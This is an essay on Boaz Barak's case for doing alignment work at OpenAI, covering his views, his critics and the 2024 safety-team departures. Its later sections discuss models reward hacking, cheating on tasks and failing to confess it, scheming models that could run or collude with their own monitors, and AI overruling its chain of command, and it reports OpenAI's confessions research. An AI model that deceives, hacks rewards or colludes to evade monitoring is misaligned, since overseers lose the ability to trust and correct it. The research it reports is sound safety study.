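# Boaz Barak's case for doing alignment work at OpenAI

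## Who Boaz Barak is and how he came to work at OpenAI

Boaz Barak is a theoretical computer scientist who splits his time between Harvard University and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. At OpenAI he works on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably do what the people entitled to direct it intend, within rules and values they endorse. OpenAI is a frontier lab, one of the few companies, along with Anthropic and Google DeepMind among others, that train the most capable AI models. These companies also do capabilities research, which makes models able to do more rather than making them safer. In blog posts, forum comments and posts on X, Barak defends doing alignment work inside such a company. He presents this as his own opinion, not OpenAI's or Harvard's.

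Many people who study the dangers of AI disagree with Barak's case for doing alignment work at OpenAI. They worry most about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, and they suspect that a safety researcher at a frontier lab mostly helps the lab develop AI faster. Barak had formed much of his answer to them before OpenAI hired him, and he held to it while better-known colleagues left.

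### From cryptography to machine learning

Barak's first field was cryptography. He took his doctorate at the Weizmann Institute in Israel in 2004, with a thesis on "non-black-box" techniques. Cryptographers had usually proved protocols secure with proofs that could run an attacker's program but not examine its code. Barak showed that proofs that use the code can reach results that those proofs cannot. The 2001 paper behind this won a "Test of Time" award two decades later, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). He went on to Princeton, Microsoft Research and then Harvard. With Sanjeev Arora he wrote *Computational Complexity: A Modern Approach*, a graduate textbook on how much time, memory or other resources a problem requires. He also worked with two physicists on how an inspector could confirm that an object is a genuine nuclear warhead without learning how it is built. In his writing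 on AI, he returns to the problem of checking the work of a party one cannot trust.

Around 2019 Barak turned to writing papers on the foundations of machine learning. "Deep Double Descent" describes how a bigger model or more data can make performance worse before it gets better. Barak wrote it with several others, including Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. In February 2023 Barak spoke at an OpenAI workshop on alignment. That year he and two Harvard colleagues held a National Science Foundation grant for theoretical work on the "near and long term" safety of generative AI.

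Barak joined OpenAI in January 2024 as a member of the technical staff. His CV lists the job under "Extended visits", next to a semester at the Weizmann Institute, and Duffy, in the Harvard Crimson's *'Hyped Just About Right'* (2024), reported that he "went on leave". Barak seems not to have published an announcement of the move, and the terms of the leave do not appear to be public. Duffy mentioned the move while describing how a gap in computing power between universities and companies was pulling academics into industry. Harvard's Kempner Institute, where Barak is an associate faculty member, had ordered almost 400 top-end graphics processors, while Meta was buying 350,000. Access to more computing power is a plausible motive for the move, though Duffy did not attribute it to Barak.

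Barak stayed on at OpenAI after the visit. On his home page he describes himself as part-time at Harvard, as a Catalyst Professor, and part-time at OpenAI from autumn 2025. His early papers at OpenAI include "Deliberative Alignment", which describes training a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. He has also been involved with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority.

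### What he thought before he joined

Three essays from 2022 and 2023 record his views as an outsider. In *Why I am not a longtermist* (2022), Barak rejected longtermism, the philosophy behind much of the concern about existential risk at the time. Longtermists hold that future people count as much as living ones and that, because there may be quadrillions of them, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs almost any present good. Barak objected that nobody can estimate such chances to better than an order of magnitude. He wrote that in a survey of a thousand experts, what one of them had for breakfast would change the average by more than the tiny probabilities in longtermists' calculations. He also doubted that anyone can reduce a risk without a measurable proxy for it, such as the number of warheads for the danger of nuclear war. On this view, long-term dangers can be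 reduced only through a series of short-term advances that people can check along the way.

Barak did not see this as a reason to ignore AI. He wrote that if someone made a convincing case for a real chance of near-term destruction, people should act to prevent it, and that society usually prepares too little. But he also wrote that humanity "can not and will not halt its progress", a premise his later writing relies heavily on. If it is true, declining to work on a technology does little to stop it. He gave little argument for this premise, and his example of a halt, a permanent extension of the Middle Ages, would be far harder to bring about than a limit on one industry.

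In November 2022, days before the release of ChatGPT, Barak published the second essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, with Ben Edelman, one of his co-authors on machine learning papers. They questioned the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and overpower humanity. They accepted that AI would surpass people in many technical fields and, for the sake of argument, that someone would build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they doubted that such a system would win, because its opponents would be humans equipped with equally advanced AI that has only short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge. The long-term system could dominate only if long-range planning itself gave it a large advantage.

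Barak and Edelman thought it would not, because the world is too chaotic. Sophisticated weather models predict better than crude ones for some days ahead, but not beyond that. They expected the same of strategy, so they thought an AI engineer would be much more valuable than an AI chief executive. They cited Swedish army test scores as evidence. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while doctors scored about 1.2 above it. They reasoned that if leadership depended mainly on raw information-processing, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

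Another argument was that developers would train AI systems on short tasks, because long ones rarely produce a useful signal, and that this would give the systems no evident reason to acquire goals that span years. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a reward for good results. If the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of running into a dead end, the chance of getting any useful signal is (1 − p)^H, which shrinks exponentially as H grows. With p at 1 per cent, about 37 per cent of attempts get through 100 steps, and about 4 in 100,000 get through 1,000. A language model with the goal of scoring well over a whole page could fill it with one repeated word, which becomes very easy to predict after the first few times. GPT-3 did not do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

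The Swedish figures are the weakest part of the case. They cover only the ordinary human range, so they cannot show how much a mind far outside it would gain. Companies also choose their chief executives for other qualities, which lowers the average score. It is also not obvious that a dangerous system needs a ten-year plan, since hacking is a short-term skill by the essay's own definition. Barak and Edelman answered that defenders would have the same tools and could use them to write software with mathematical proofs of security, so progress in capabilities would also improve safety. They conceded in a footnote that training on short tasks might accidentally produce long-term goals, but thought this would be easier to avoid than aligning a system built to have them would be. Their premise that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings is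 now out of date. Reinforcement learning is central to how labs train their models, and it dominates the reading list for the lecture on training in *CS 2881R* (2025), Barak's Harvard course.

By April 2023 GPT-4 was out, and Barak was lecturing on safety in his deep learning class. The blog post that came out of the lecture, *Thoughts on AI safety*, has more on what to do. In it he considered two pictures of a superhuman AI: a genie, which grants a wish to the letter and ruins the person who made it, and an alien, which is intelligent but has no single aim. He thought the genie was a poor fit because reinforcement learning was then a small final stage in training a model that had learned almost everything from imitating text. Anthropic had trained a similar model on about 10¹¹ tokens (fragments of words) in the first stage and only about 10⁵ human judgments in the last. He saw the underlying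 model as an imitation of all of humanity rather than an alien, and expected good and bad actors alike to share it. The comparison of quantities has since weakened, as has the argument about horizons, because labs now put far more of their effort into the later stage.

His constructive idea came from complexity theory, where checking an answer is generally easier than finding it. He borrowed a rule from the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Let T_g be the time a person needs to produce a solution, T_v the time needed to check one, and p the probability that the model's answer is right. Someone who always checks the model's answer, and does the work by hand if it fails, spends T_v + (1 − p)T_g on average. This is faster than working alone whenever T_v < p·T_g, even if the model is often wrong. But the rule assumes that the check catches every error, and it counts only time, not the harm an undetected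 error might do. Barak admitted that nobody yet had a way to reliably drive a machine-learning system's error rate towards zero by putting more effort into checking.

When Barak went to OpenAI nine months later, he thought an AI takeover was unlikely, took a wide range of other harms seriously, and believed that safety would come through measurable work on existing systems. A frontier lab is a natural place to do that work.

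### The safety organisation he entered

Another complexity theorist, Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas, had gone to OpenAI before Barak. He announced in his blog post *OpenAI!* that he would take leave to study the theoretical foundations of AI safety there, with Sutskever, Jan Leike and John Schulman among his colleagues. Sutskever and Leike later led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over four years.

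Barak had been at OpenAI for about four months when this arrangement ended. OpenAI announced on 14 May 2024 that Sutskever was leaving (OpenAI, 2024). Leike resigned the same week, saying that safety had come second to products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and said the team's work would be more deeply integrated with the other research teams (Axios, 2024). A few days later Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received the promised computing power. On 28 May Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission" (*The Breaking Point*, 2025).

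Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed him to Anthropic in August. His case is less clear-cut, because he said OpenAI's executives had been committed to the area, according to NBC DFW, and he left Anthropic after only five months. He went to a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*. Fortune (2024) listed seven other researchers who had left OpenAI by the end of that August, and it interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April.

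A writer for Lawfare concluded that the best explanation for these departures was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Aaronson, who had belonged to the Superalignment team, disagreed in *Openness on OpenAI*. He wrote that in two years he had met nobody there who laughed at safety in private, and that the people he knew were "dead serious" about the mission. He also thought it fair for outsiders to ask whether good intentions can survive bad incentives. The evidence that OpenAI broke a promise about resources is strong, since it comes from the team's own head and several people close to its work, but the evidence that it acted in bad faith is weaker.

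Resources, though, were the difficult issue for a researcher who stayed. Leike had held more authority over alignment than Barak did, and he had concluded that he could not get the work done at OpenAI. He then joined another frontier lab, so his example was a reason to avoid OpenAI in particular rather than lab work in general. Barak therefore had to defend both working at a frontier lab and choosing OpenAI when a rival was hiring the people who had left.

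### The Harvard course

Barak returned to teaching in autumn 2025 with a graduate course on AI safety, CS 2881. In his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), he named measurement and scale as the course's two main concerns, much in the spirit of his 2022 essays. He wanted students to ask whether each danger and each remedy gets better or worse as models grow. Applicants had to replicate a variant of an experiment on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on narrowly bad examples makes it behave badly in general.

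The syllabus disclosed a potential conflict of interest. Barak wrote there that he would consider it a great success if graduates worked on safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. A few weeks into the term, in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), he called the potential conflict obvious and said he was not yet sure how well he was handling it, since he could get speakers from OpenAI more easily and knew its methods best. The guest list suggests that he tried to balance this, with Nicholas Carlini, Keri Warr and Jack Lindsey coming from Anthropic and Neel Nanda from Google DeepMind. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, two organisations that study how AI systems might deceive their developers, led the session on scheming.

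For his autumn 2026 course, Barak also invited people who had left OpenAI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Kokotajlo, by then one of the best-known critics of the frontier labs, were guests at the 24 September lecture on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Two weeks later Schulman spoke about alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task its trainers intended.

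## The reasons he gives for working inside a lab, and the objections

Barak has made his case for working inside a lab in scattered remarks, mainly comments on LessWrong, a forum where people debate existential risk. In the longest comment, he admits to being "obviously biased" as a member of OpenAI's alignment team. He urges researchers to choose work that does measurable good soon, rejects the idea that such work could backfire by making AI look safer than it is, and denies that safety staff at OpenAI lack power. In a separate thread in 2026, he added that a researcher learns more by running experiments than by reading about them.

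Most opponents of lab work write about frontier labs in general, or about OpenAI as an employer, without responding to Barak. Only some of their arguments are relevant to his.

### Work with measurable effects

Barak advises people to take a job where they have a "measurable positive impact in the near term", by which he means "O(1) years", computer science notation for a constant number, here a few years rather than decades. He thinks the future beyond that is too uncertain to plan for, as he argued in his 2022 essay against longtermism. A researcher trying to make a model lie less often can find out within months whether the attempt worked, while someone working on a theory of how to control a superintelligence may never find out whether the theory is right.

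But companies also like measurable improvements, and will often pay for them without prompting from people who care about safety. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* puts this in economic terms. An AI company loses money when its models cause harm that leads to lawsuits or regulation, so it will fund safety until another dollar spent there brings in no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. Someone who joins to train a model to refuse harmful requests does not change that stopping point. The company would have found another person to do the work, so the recruit's contribution is roughly zero. It may even be slightly negative if the company would have had to pay more for someone equally good who had no interest in the cause.

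This assumes that the company knows what safety is worth to it, and that one good researcher can replace another. The post acknowledges that a person who cares will probably do the job better than commercial incentives alone would require. The argument is strongest for work that protects the company's own product, and weaker for a published method that rivals can copy, because the company gets only part of the benefit. Barak's advice does not distinguish between these two kinds of work. To follow it and also meet the objection, a researcher would have to ask whether the work's effect is measurable and whether the company would have produced that effect anyway, which is much harder to check.

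### Warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that might prompt people to act. Some people who fear extinction worry that safety teams will prevent these incidents without solving the underlying problem. The public and governments would then stay calm until a failure too big to recover from. If that is right, making today's models safer could increase the long-term danger.

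Barak replies that he has long been strongly suspicious of any argument for making things worse now so that they will be better later. People who try this, he writes, "usually succeed in the former but not in the latter". He adds that nobody can control how harmful the next warning shot will be; it could kill more people than it would take to get a law passed.

This seems right as an argument against sabotage, but few of Barak's opponents defend sabotage. In one LessWrong discussion of the problem, a participant rejected deliberately causing an incident and thought that anyone who knows a concrete fix that would save lives should obviously apply it. That left the choice of what to study for the next several years. A researcher who expects a line of work to patch small failures while hiding larger ones is not obliged to spend a career on it. Barak's rule gives little guidance in choosing a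 topic, since every choice leaves some present harm unaddressed. But the researcher also needs some reason to believe that the patch will hide more than it fixes, and it is hard to see how anyone could test that belief in time.

A lab may also be able to get a warning without anyone being hurt, by leaving out one part of a model's safety training and seeing what happens. If the model then starts to talk about breaking into the developer's servers, the developer learns that the model's good behaviour depends on a small part of its training. The experiment requires control over how a model is trained, which is a reason to work inside a lab.

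Barak's rule can also be used to argue against working in a lab. A common defence of safety-minded people who build frontier AI is that they speed up a dangerous technology a little now so that careful people will be in charge of it later, and Barak distrusts this kind of argument. To answer the objection, he has to claim that his work does more good than harm today, which depends on how much it also helps the company build more capable models.

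### What a researcher learns by running experiments

Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), guessed that seeing public and semi-public information, including rumours, 2.5 months early would help him as much as a company's private information would today. This was close to the median view of the company staff he had asked. He thought the most important thing insiders knew was how companies train models to be aligned, what goes wrong and how they deal with it, and that architecture and algorithms mattered least. He gave the example of "character training", which shapes a model's personality and values. He thought very little was public about how companies implement it.

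Barak replied that even someone with passive access to everything inside a lab would gain less than someone who could run experiments there. He compared this with the difference between off-policy and on-policy reinforcement learning. A policy is a system's rule for choosing actions. An on-policy learner tries actions that its current policy selects and learns from the results, while an off-policy learner studies a record of actions that another policy chose. Off-policy methods commonly weight each recorded action by π(a)/μ(a), where π(a) is the probability that the learner would take action a and μ(a) is the probability that the recorded policy would. If the recorded policy would never take an action, μ(a) is zero and no weighting can recover what would have happened.

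A report on someone else's experiment is limited in the same way. It covers what the experimenters wanted to know, but the reader may want to know what happens with a different reward or a smaller model. Barak counts being able to question the people who ran the experiment as part of the benefit. That narrows the gap between him and Shlegeris, who talks to lab researchers all the time, though they can tell an outsider only what their employers permit. Shlegeris had also set aside advantages other than information, such as early use of the newest models. The two claims are compatible, because the secrets may be worth only a couple of months while the ability to experiment is worth a good deal more.

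Barak's own research on confessions gives a way to test this. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Barak and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking, a version of the company's model that reasons before it answers, to write confessions, which are separate reports on whether it broke its instructions. The model first answers as usual. The researchers then ask it to list the instructions it was supposed to follow, how well it followed them, and where it was unsure. Another model grades the confession only for honesty, and that grade does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a programming task therefore keeps any reward it earned by cheating and earns more by admitting it. The researchers expected that admitting the truth would be easier than inventing a lie the grader would believe.

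They tested the model in situations that were not in this training and were designed to induce it to make up facts, ignore instructions, scheme or hack its reward. On average it broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4 per cent of cases. That total includes cases where the model had done nothing wrong, so the failure rate among actual violations is higher. If it misbehaved half the time, for example, it failed to admit nearly 9 per cent of its violations. Training improved honesty only modestly, since the model often confessed when asked even before the training. Many of the failures seem to have come from confusion rather than concealment, because a model cannot confess to an error it has not detected. Confessions also report bad behaviour only after it has happened.

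Little in the recipe requires a frontier lab. Researchers need a model they can train, a set of tasks and a second model to do the grading. A university group with enough computing power could try it on an open-weight model, one whose parameters have been published. That group could not train GPT-5 Thinking or work inside the process that produced it. This matters because confessions are supposed to counteract habits instilled by a company's own training, and those habits may differ in an open model. Access was probably more important for showing that the method works on a product people use than for coming up with it. Replications on several open models would show how much of the result is specific to OpenAI's models, and would test Barak's claim better than anything OpenAI could publish alone.

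An outsider might also get some of this access without becoming an employee. *Let's have more partial insiders* divides an insider's position into parts, including the right to fine-tune a model (train it further), access to internal research tools, knowledge of what the lab will train next, and the ability to argue with its leaders or veto a decision. A lab could give an outside researcher the first two while keeping its plans secret. Barak's argument is about the freedom to experiment, so it supports such arrangements almost as well as it supports taking a job at a lab.

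Inside knowledge also has a drawback. One commenter on Shlegeris's post pointed out that employees who are sure their company holds the secret to something may ignore outside work on it. Shlegeris expected the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term as competition pushes companies to release models quickly. He thought it might then grow sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research and the leading company no longer needs to release anything. If he is right, the best reason to work inside a lab won't apply for some time. That is hard to reconcile with Barak's advice to judge a job by its effects over a few years, unless the advantage grows within those years.

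### "Deeds rather than words"

Barak knows that OpenAI's safety staff look weak from the outside. He writes that it "does not feel at all" that way from within, and that people across all the company's teams have heard the warning shots "loud and clear". He declines to defend the claim, saying that outsiders should not have to take the company's word for it, and he hopes OpenAI will show improvement with "deeds rather than words".

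That is a fair standard, and it means his testimony should count for little until there are actions to judge it by. A researcher can feel influential for years in a company that happens to want the same things, so the feeling is evidence only when a safety measure would delay a product or cost a lot of money. His remark also partly supports the people he disagrees with about warning shots. If alarming incidents have changed minds throughout OpenAI, then incidents do make companies more careful, though it doesn't follow that anyone should hope for more of them.

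The Lawfare writer took the 2024 departures as a sign that OpenAI had stopped caring about catastrophic risk, but shared much of Barak's view of the opportunity there. The writer reasoned that OpenAI had the best models to study, talented colleagues and immense resources, and was arguably the best place from which to sound the alarm about a dangerous system, so people who feared a catastrophe gave up a great deal by leaving. The inference that OpenAI had stopped caring is reasonable but too strong. Some people leave labs because they find the work unpleasant or think their research will go better elsewhere, and a rival lab offered many of the same advantages.

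Other safety researchers have tried to estimate how much a small group could do inside a company that did not share its worries. They imagined a group of ten among about 1,000 researchers, which would get 1 per cent of the computing power by headcount. One participant thought the ten might argue their way up to 3 per cent. Another expected about 0.3 per cent, because the company would value their work less than its other research. The participants also disagreed about whether the ten could find useful measures that made nobody else's job harder. The sceptic thought there were almost none, except possibly monitoring the company's internal use of AI after the fact, but still thought a group could do useful safety work with 0.3 per cent of the computing power. Even on a pessimistic view of OpenAI, then, Barak could be doing some good there without much say over what the company does.

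### The case against every lab job

The broadest opposition comes from people who advise engineers to refuse any job at a frontier lab, including safety jobs. They think these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that none is on track to control it. They argue that most safety work there either helps the next product or gives the company an excuse to continue. Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers presented it as a way to get models to do what people want, and it ended up making chatbots marketable.

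Defenders of lab work answer that the overlap between alignment and capabilities is unavoidable, because a method that makes a model follow its users' intentions also makes it more useful. They argue that a researcher who refuses to contribute to capabilities will therefore contribute little to alignment. One OpenAI researcher has nevertheless tried to separate the two, avoiding work on the Model Spec and on making human feedback more effective, and instead studying how a model's behaviour goes wrong when training pushes too hard on an imperfect measure. Some of Barak's work is of the kind this researcher avoids.

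One exchange shows how much the disagreement depends on guesses. A defender of lab work said that if labs had even a 20 per cent chance of producing an aligned superintelligence, one person who raised it to 20.01 per cent would have done something heroic. A critic asked what would be lost in exchange. Suppose that non-profit researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of success given enough time, and that helping a lab shortens the time they have. If the two efforts are independent and one success is enough, the chance that everyone fails is the labs' chance of failure times the non-profits', or 0.8 × 0.2. Raising the labs' chance of success by 0.01 percentage points cuts this by 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.002 points. Lowering the non-profits' chance by 0.0025 points adds 0.8 × 0.0025, which is also 0.002 points, and cancels the gain.

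Nobody can estimate effects of that size. Barak's old complaint about longtermist arithmetic applies to both sides, and it is a good reason to prefer work whose results people can see. The calculation also assumes that the company that builds superintelligence first would use a solution found elsewhere. To do so, it would presumably need staff who understood the solution and could apply it. This may be the best argument for having alignment researchers in labs, though it is less clear that the labs need one more. The argument does not require these researchers to be better at research than their colleagues outside.

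Critics also say that safety teams lend the companies legitimacy, because a lab with respected alignment researchers looks responsible to politicians and recruits. Yet a mass resignation might damage that reputation less than the critics expect. Much of the ordinary work of finishing a model is getting it to do what users want, and a company could present this to politicians as alignment research no matter who did it. *A frontier AI company should shut down* proposes that a whole company stop, which would show governments that its warnings about extinction were sincere and make its rivals less sure that everyone else would race ahead. The post concedes that this would probably not be enough to produce a coordinated slowdown. An individual employee cannot send such a signal, and leaving quietly would signal very little.

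Another worry is that safety research could raise P(doom), an informal term for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, by putting the companies that apply it at a disadvantage. According to *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, only cautious labs will adopt new safeguards as long as no government enforces them, and careless labs will release their models sooner, with fewer checks. This supports regulation more than it counts against research, since a regulator can hardly require safeguards that nobody has invented, but it does count against treating technical work as sufficient.

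In 2024 the dispute spread to whether 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, should list jobs at AI labs on its job board. In February Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, commenting on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, defended the listings, saying that working at the labs, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. Another commenter asked whether such recommendations made the labs look virtuous. After that spring's departures from OpenAI, critics called on the charity to remove all the company's jobs. The head of the job board replied that they had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to existential safety, and that the board now listed only the company's information-security and direct safety roles. They added that a listing was not an endorsement. The critics answered that readers would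 take it as one, and that 80,000 Hours should at least warn them about the company's record.

Barak partly agrees with his critics. He does not claim that OpenAI or any other frontier lab is the best place for a safety researcher. He writes that there is "no generic answer", and that people with the skills to work at a lab have plenty of other good options if they feel that their work there does not matter. The critic who proposed removing OpenAI's jobs also allowed that some individuals might do well to go there with a clear plan, but objected to sending inexperienced people through a public list. 80,000 Hours later came to a similar view in *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, which treats such jobs as an important option whose impact is hard to assess, and warns that some of them could do substantial harm. The remaining dispute is over whether safety researchers should take these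 jobs by default, and Barak's case cannot settle it because he concedes that there is no generic answer.

Some critics want lab researchers to speak out but don't ask them to quit. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) asks them to say openly that a saner world would coordinate not to build AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know how to do it safely. They could keep their jobs and stay on good terms with their employers by adding that they intend to win until enough others cooperate. This would be a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, though a large company that fears the headlines may be reluctant to let employees speak to journalists.

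Not everyone who favours a halt thinks it is worth campaigning for yet. One participant in the discussion of *Safety researchers should take a public stance* was about 70 per cent confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement, provided it covered hardware and algorithms, but was preparing for a later push, perhaps after a warning shot. Barak already writes about AI risk in public under his own name. But before he joined OpenAI, he doubted that the danger was existential and denied that the world could agree to stop, and he would have to accept both claims to make the statement that the post asks for.

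## The view of AI risk behind those reasons

Barak's advice to look for measurable effects within a few years relies on his expectation that the AI systems that could cause a catastrophe will have a lot in common with today's. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he predicted that within two to four years AI would reach the technical level of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning it could do most intellectual work as well as people can. He assumed that these systems would largely be scaled-up versions of current models. If so, researchers can develop and test safety methods now, and they should be wary of any method that shows no sign of working on existing models.

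Barak made six claims, deliberately without hedges. AI safety will not solve itself, and an "AI scientist" will not solve it either. Alignment is about robust, reasonable compliance, not about loving humanity. Detection is more important than prevention. Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. And humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

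### Why safety will not take care of itself

Barak sees some truth in the idea that the market will solve alignment. A model that ignores instructions is less useful, so companies have a reason to fix it, and that reason gets stronger as models do more important work. But markets and institutions adapt slowly. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, yet the industry needed 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of about 100. AI developers have much less time, and they have no single outcome to count, as airlines can count safe landings.

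In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (June 2025), Barak added that competition pushes companies to be first to market, while the worst dangers are rare, slow to appear and expensive even to measure. He argued that companies will spend too little on preventing these dangers because society would bear most of the harm. This is a good reply to the view that the market already pays for enough safety, but it does not answer the economic objection to taking the job, which was that one more recruit might not raise the amount a company spends on safety.

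Some researchers hope to build an AI that is expert at AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful systems. Barak doubts there will be time to solve alignment between building such an AI and deploying powerful systems. Companies release models as they improve, and the models' abilities develop at different rates, so by the time a model can do expert safety research unaided, people will already be using similar systems where mistakes have serious consequences.

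He also expects safety to come from many layers of protection, some of which take years to install. Cryptographers knew in 1996 that MD5, a way of computing a short fingerprint of a file, had weaknesses, but many systems still used it in 2020. One reader objected that an AI scientist might produce many insights rather than one. That is fair, but it doesn't remove the delay, because a security fix doesn't help someone whose computer has no safe way to receive it.

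Barak therefore wants companies to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety at all times, though he did not say how high. OpenAI made roughly this kind of promise to its Superalignment team and reportedly did not keep it.

Barak's case for detection starts with people who misuse models. Someone determined to build a weapon will not give up when a model refuses to help. An attacker has to defeat the refusal only once, but has to avoid detection on every query. A LessWrong commenter who broadly agreed with all six claims thought that many of Barak's arguments for them addressed the wrong danger. The commenter thought misuse through a company's service was a tiny fraction of the risk, and that detection mattered more for catching a scheming model, one that hides its own goals, because the evidence might change what companies do. Barak answered that he likes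 to use examples that already exist, and that any world with a few misaligned AIs in it would need some detection. An important difference between the two dangers is that a scheming model might run the monitoring system, while a person who misuses a model usually does not.

Commenters also disputed his claim that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. Barak had compared such a system to North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons but is a pariah today. He thinks the damage a hostile party can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, which he measures roughly by computing power. A critic replied that a defence can be possible in principle but beyond a civilisation's means, as stopping an asteroid would have been in 1825. Barak thought that the intelligence of 5,000 biologists preparing for an attack would have a good chance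 against that of 50 planning one. He may be right about biology, but his claim has to hold for every dangerous technology that AI might help to invent, perhaps within a few years.

### Compliance before values

Barak wants a model to follow the letter of its specification where that is clear, and otherwise to follow its spirit in a way people would find reasonable. He would judge what is reasonable by what a jury of ordinary people would think, rather than by what ethicists would. The logician Kurt Gödel claimed to have found a contradiction in the US Constitution that would allow a dictatorship. Barak wants models that are smart enough to notice such a loophole and reasonable enough not to act on it.

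Barak later turned this into a definition of solving technical alignment. It requires that people can train AIs of any level of intelligence to do their best to follow the words and intent of instructions. People must also be able to question these AIs and get a faithful account, in as much detail as they want, of what the AIs did, saw and reasoned. He believes both are achievable, but he did not defend that belief in the essay.

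Barak expects better and better approximations to alignment rather than a guarantee, and compares this to cryptography. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so ten more bits make the attacker's work about 1,000 times harder while adding little work for the defender. If the attacker's work grew only with the square of the defender's, the defender would have to do about 32 times as much work to get the same increase. Barak calls the exponential relationship extremely lucky, and admits that nobody knows how the reliability of alignment depends on the resources put into it.

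A commenter on the January essay agreed that models might not need to care about people for things to go well, but thought that caring would help. People find it much harder to tell a model what would make their lives meaningful than to tell it to make them money. The commenter also cited an experiment by Kundu and colleagues in which training a model on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity made it about as harmless as training it on many specific rules did.

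Barak replied that he does want models to care about humans, but disagrees about priority. He would hold models to the same rule as judges, who may appeal to moral principles where the law is unclear but not to overturn a clear law. In 2026 Barak wrote that he was not an "intent alignment absolutist", because instructions and policies can never cover every case and models need good values to interpret them and to handle unforeseen situations. This puts more weight on values than his slogan about compliance did, though his January essay had already allowed models to use them where the rules leave gaps.

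Barak accepts that this order of priority has a drawback. It rules out an AI that would overrule its chain of command on moral grounds, even in a case like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of a nuclear attack to be false and did not pass it on as real. Barak would leave it to humans to decide when to break the rules.

Governments could exploit that obedience. Officials who leak or refuse orders have often protected the public, and a government could replace them with AI systems that do neither. In *Beren's Essay on Obedience and Alignment*, Beren Millidge, who was not writing about Barak, is "deeply pessimistic" about any future that depends on the virtue of whoever commands such systems. Barak shares the fear but rejects the remedy of building AIs that would refuse to take part in a power grab. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026),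 he argued that an AI in a classified facility would seldom know enough to recognise a power grab, and that it would be undemocratic for companies to build an "AI Snowden" that leaks secrets.

He would rely on oversight instead. Legislatures, courts, the press and ordinary citizens would have strong AI of their own, and AI monitors could read classified material that no human inspector is allowed to see, because people can erase a monitor's memory afterwards. This could work well while those institutions are independent. But a government that had already captured them would also control their monitors, which would be obedient too.

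### Four graphs drawn from intuition

By March 2026, Barak was more specific about where he thought the field stood. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he drew four trends to show what he called his intuitions, without plotting data.

Capabilities rise exponentially in the first graph. Barak cited measurements by METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete. He thought the curve might be starting to bend upwards as AI speeds up its own development.

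The second graph is about alignment. Barak thinks alignment also improves as models become more capable, but too slowly for the work people give them. If a new model makes half as many serious errors per task, but people trust it with four times as many tasks where a serious error is possible, the number of serious errors doubles even though the model is better aligned. He describes his research as an attempt to make the alignment line steeper.

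In the third, models have arguably passed the point where people can reliably supervise them, and alignment has kept improving anyway. Barak had feared that it would plateau once training on human judgments stopped producing gains. He attributes the continued improvement to the absence of very significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use models to monitor other models. He considers this perhaps the best news in AI safety so far.

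The last graph covers society's readiness, where Barak saw the worst news because governments were not preparing for biological and cyber threats, economic disruption or the abuse of AI by the state. He thought this lack of preparation was perhaps the best argument for pausing AI, but he considered a pause infeasible and doubted that governments would use the time well.

Graphs like these cannot show whether alignment is catching up with the stakes, because the two have no common unit. Barak says that models have improved on several real measures, including how well they comply with their specifications. But he warns that if models became schemers, it would be hard even to measure their alignment, because they are already good at recognising their situation, so his confidence in the second graph depends on the third.

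### Can copies of a model monitor each other?

Barak's answer rests on what he calls "bounded misalignment". He argues that when a current model fails at a task, the failure is usually related to the task. The model may follow an instruction literally but miss its point, or break a common-sense rule in order to finish. It generally does not pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. He admits that he has not defined the term precisely or proved that it describes current models.

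He explained why this matters with an example from teaching. A professor with twin brothers in a class would be unwise to let one proctor the other's exam, yet developers regularly have one copy of a model monitor another. According to Barak, this works because each copy basically does the task it was given, whether that is doing the job or reporting how well it was done. If the copies had an agenda independent of their instructions, 100 monitors would be no better than one, since all would collude with the model they were watching.

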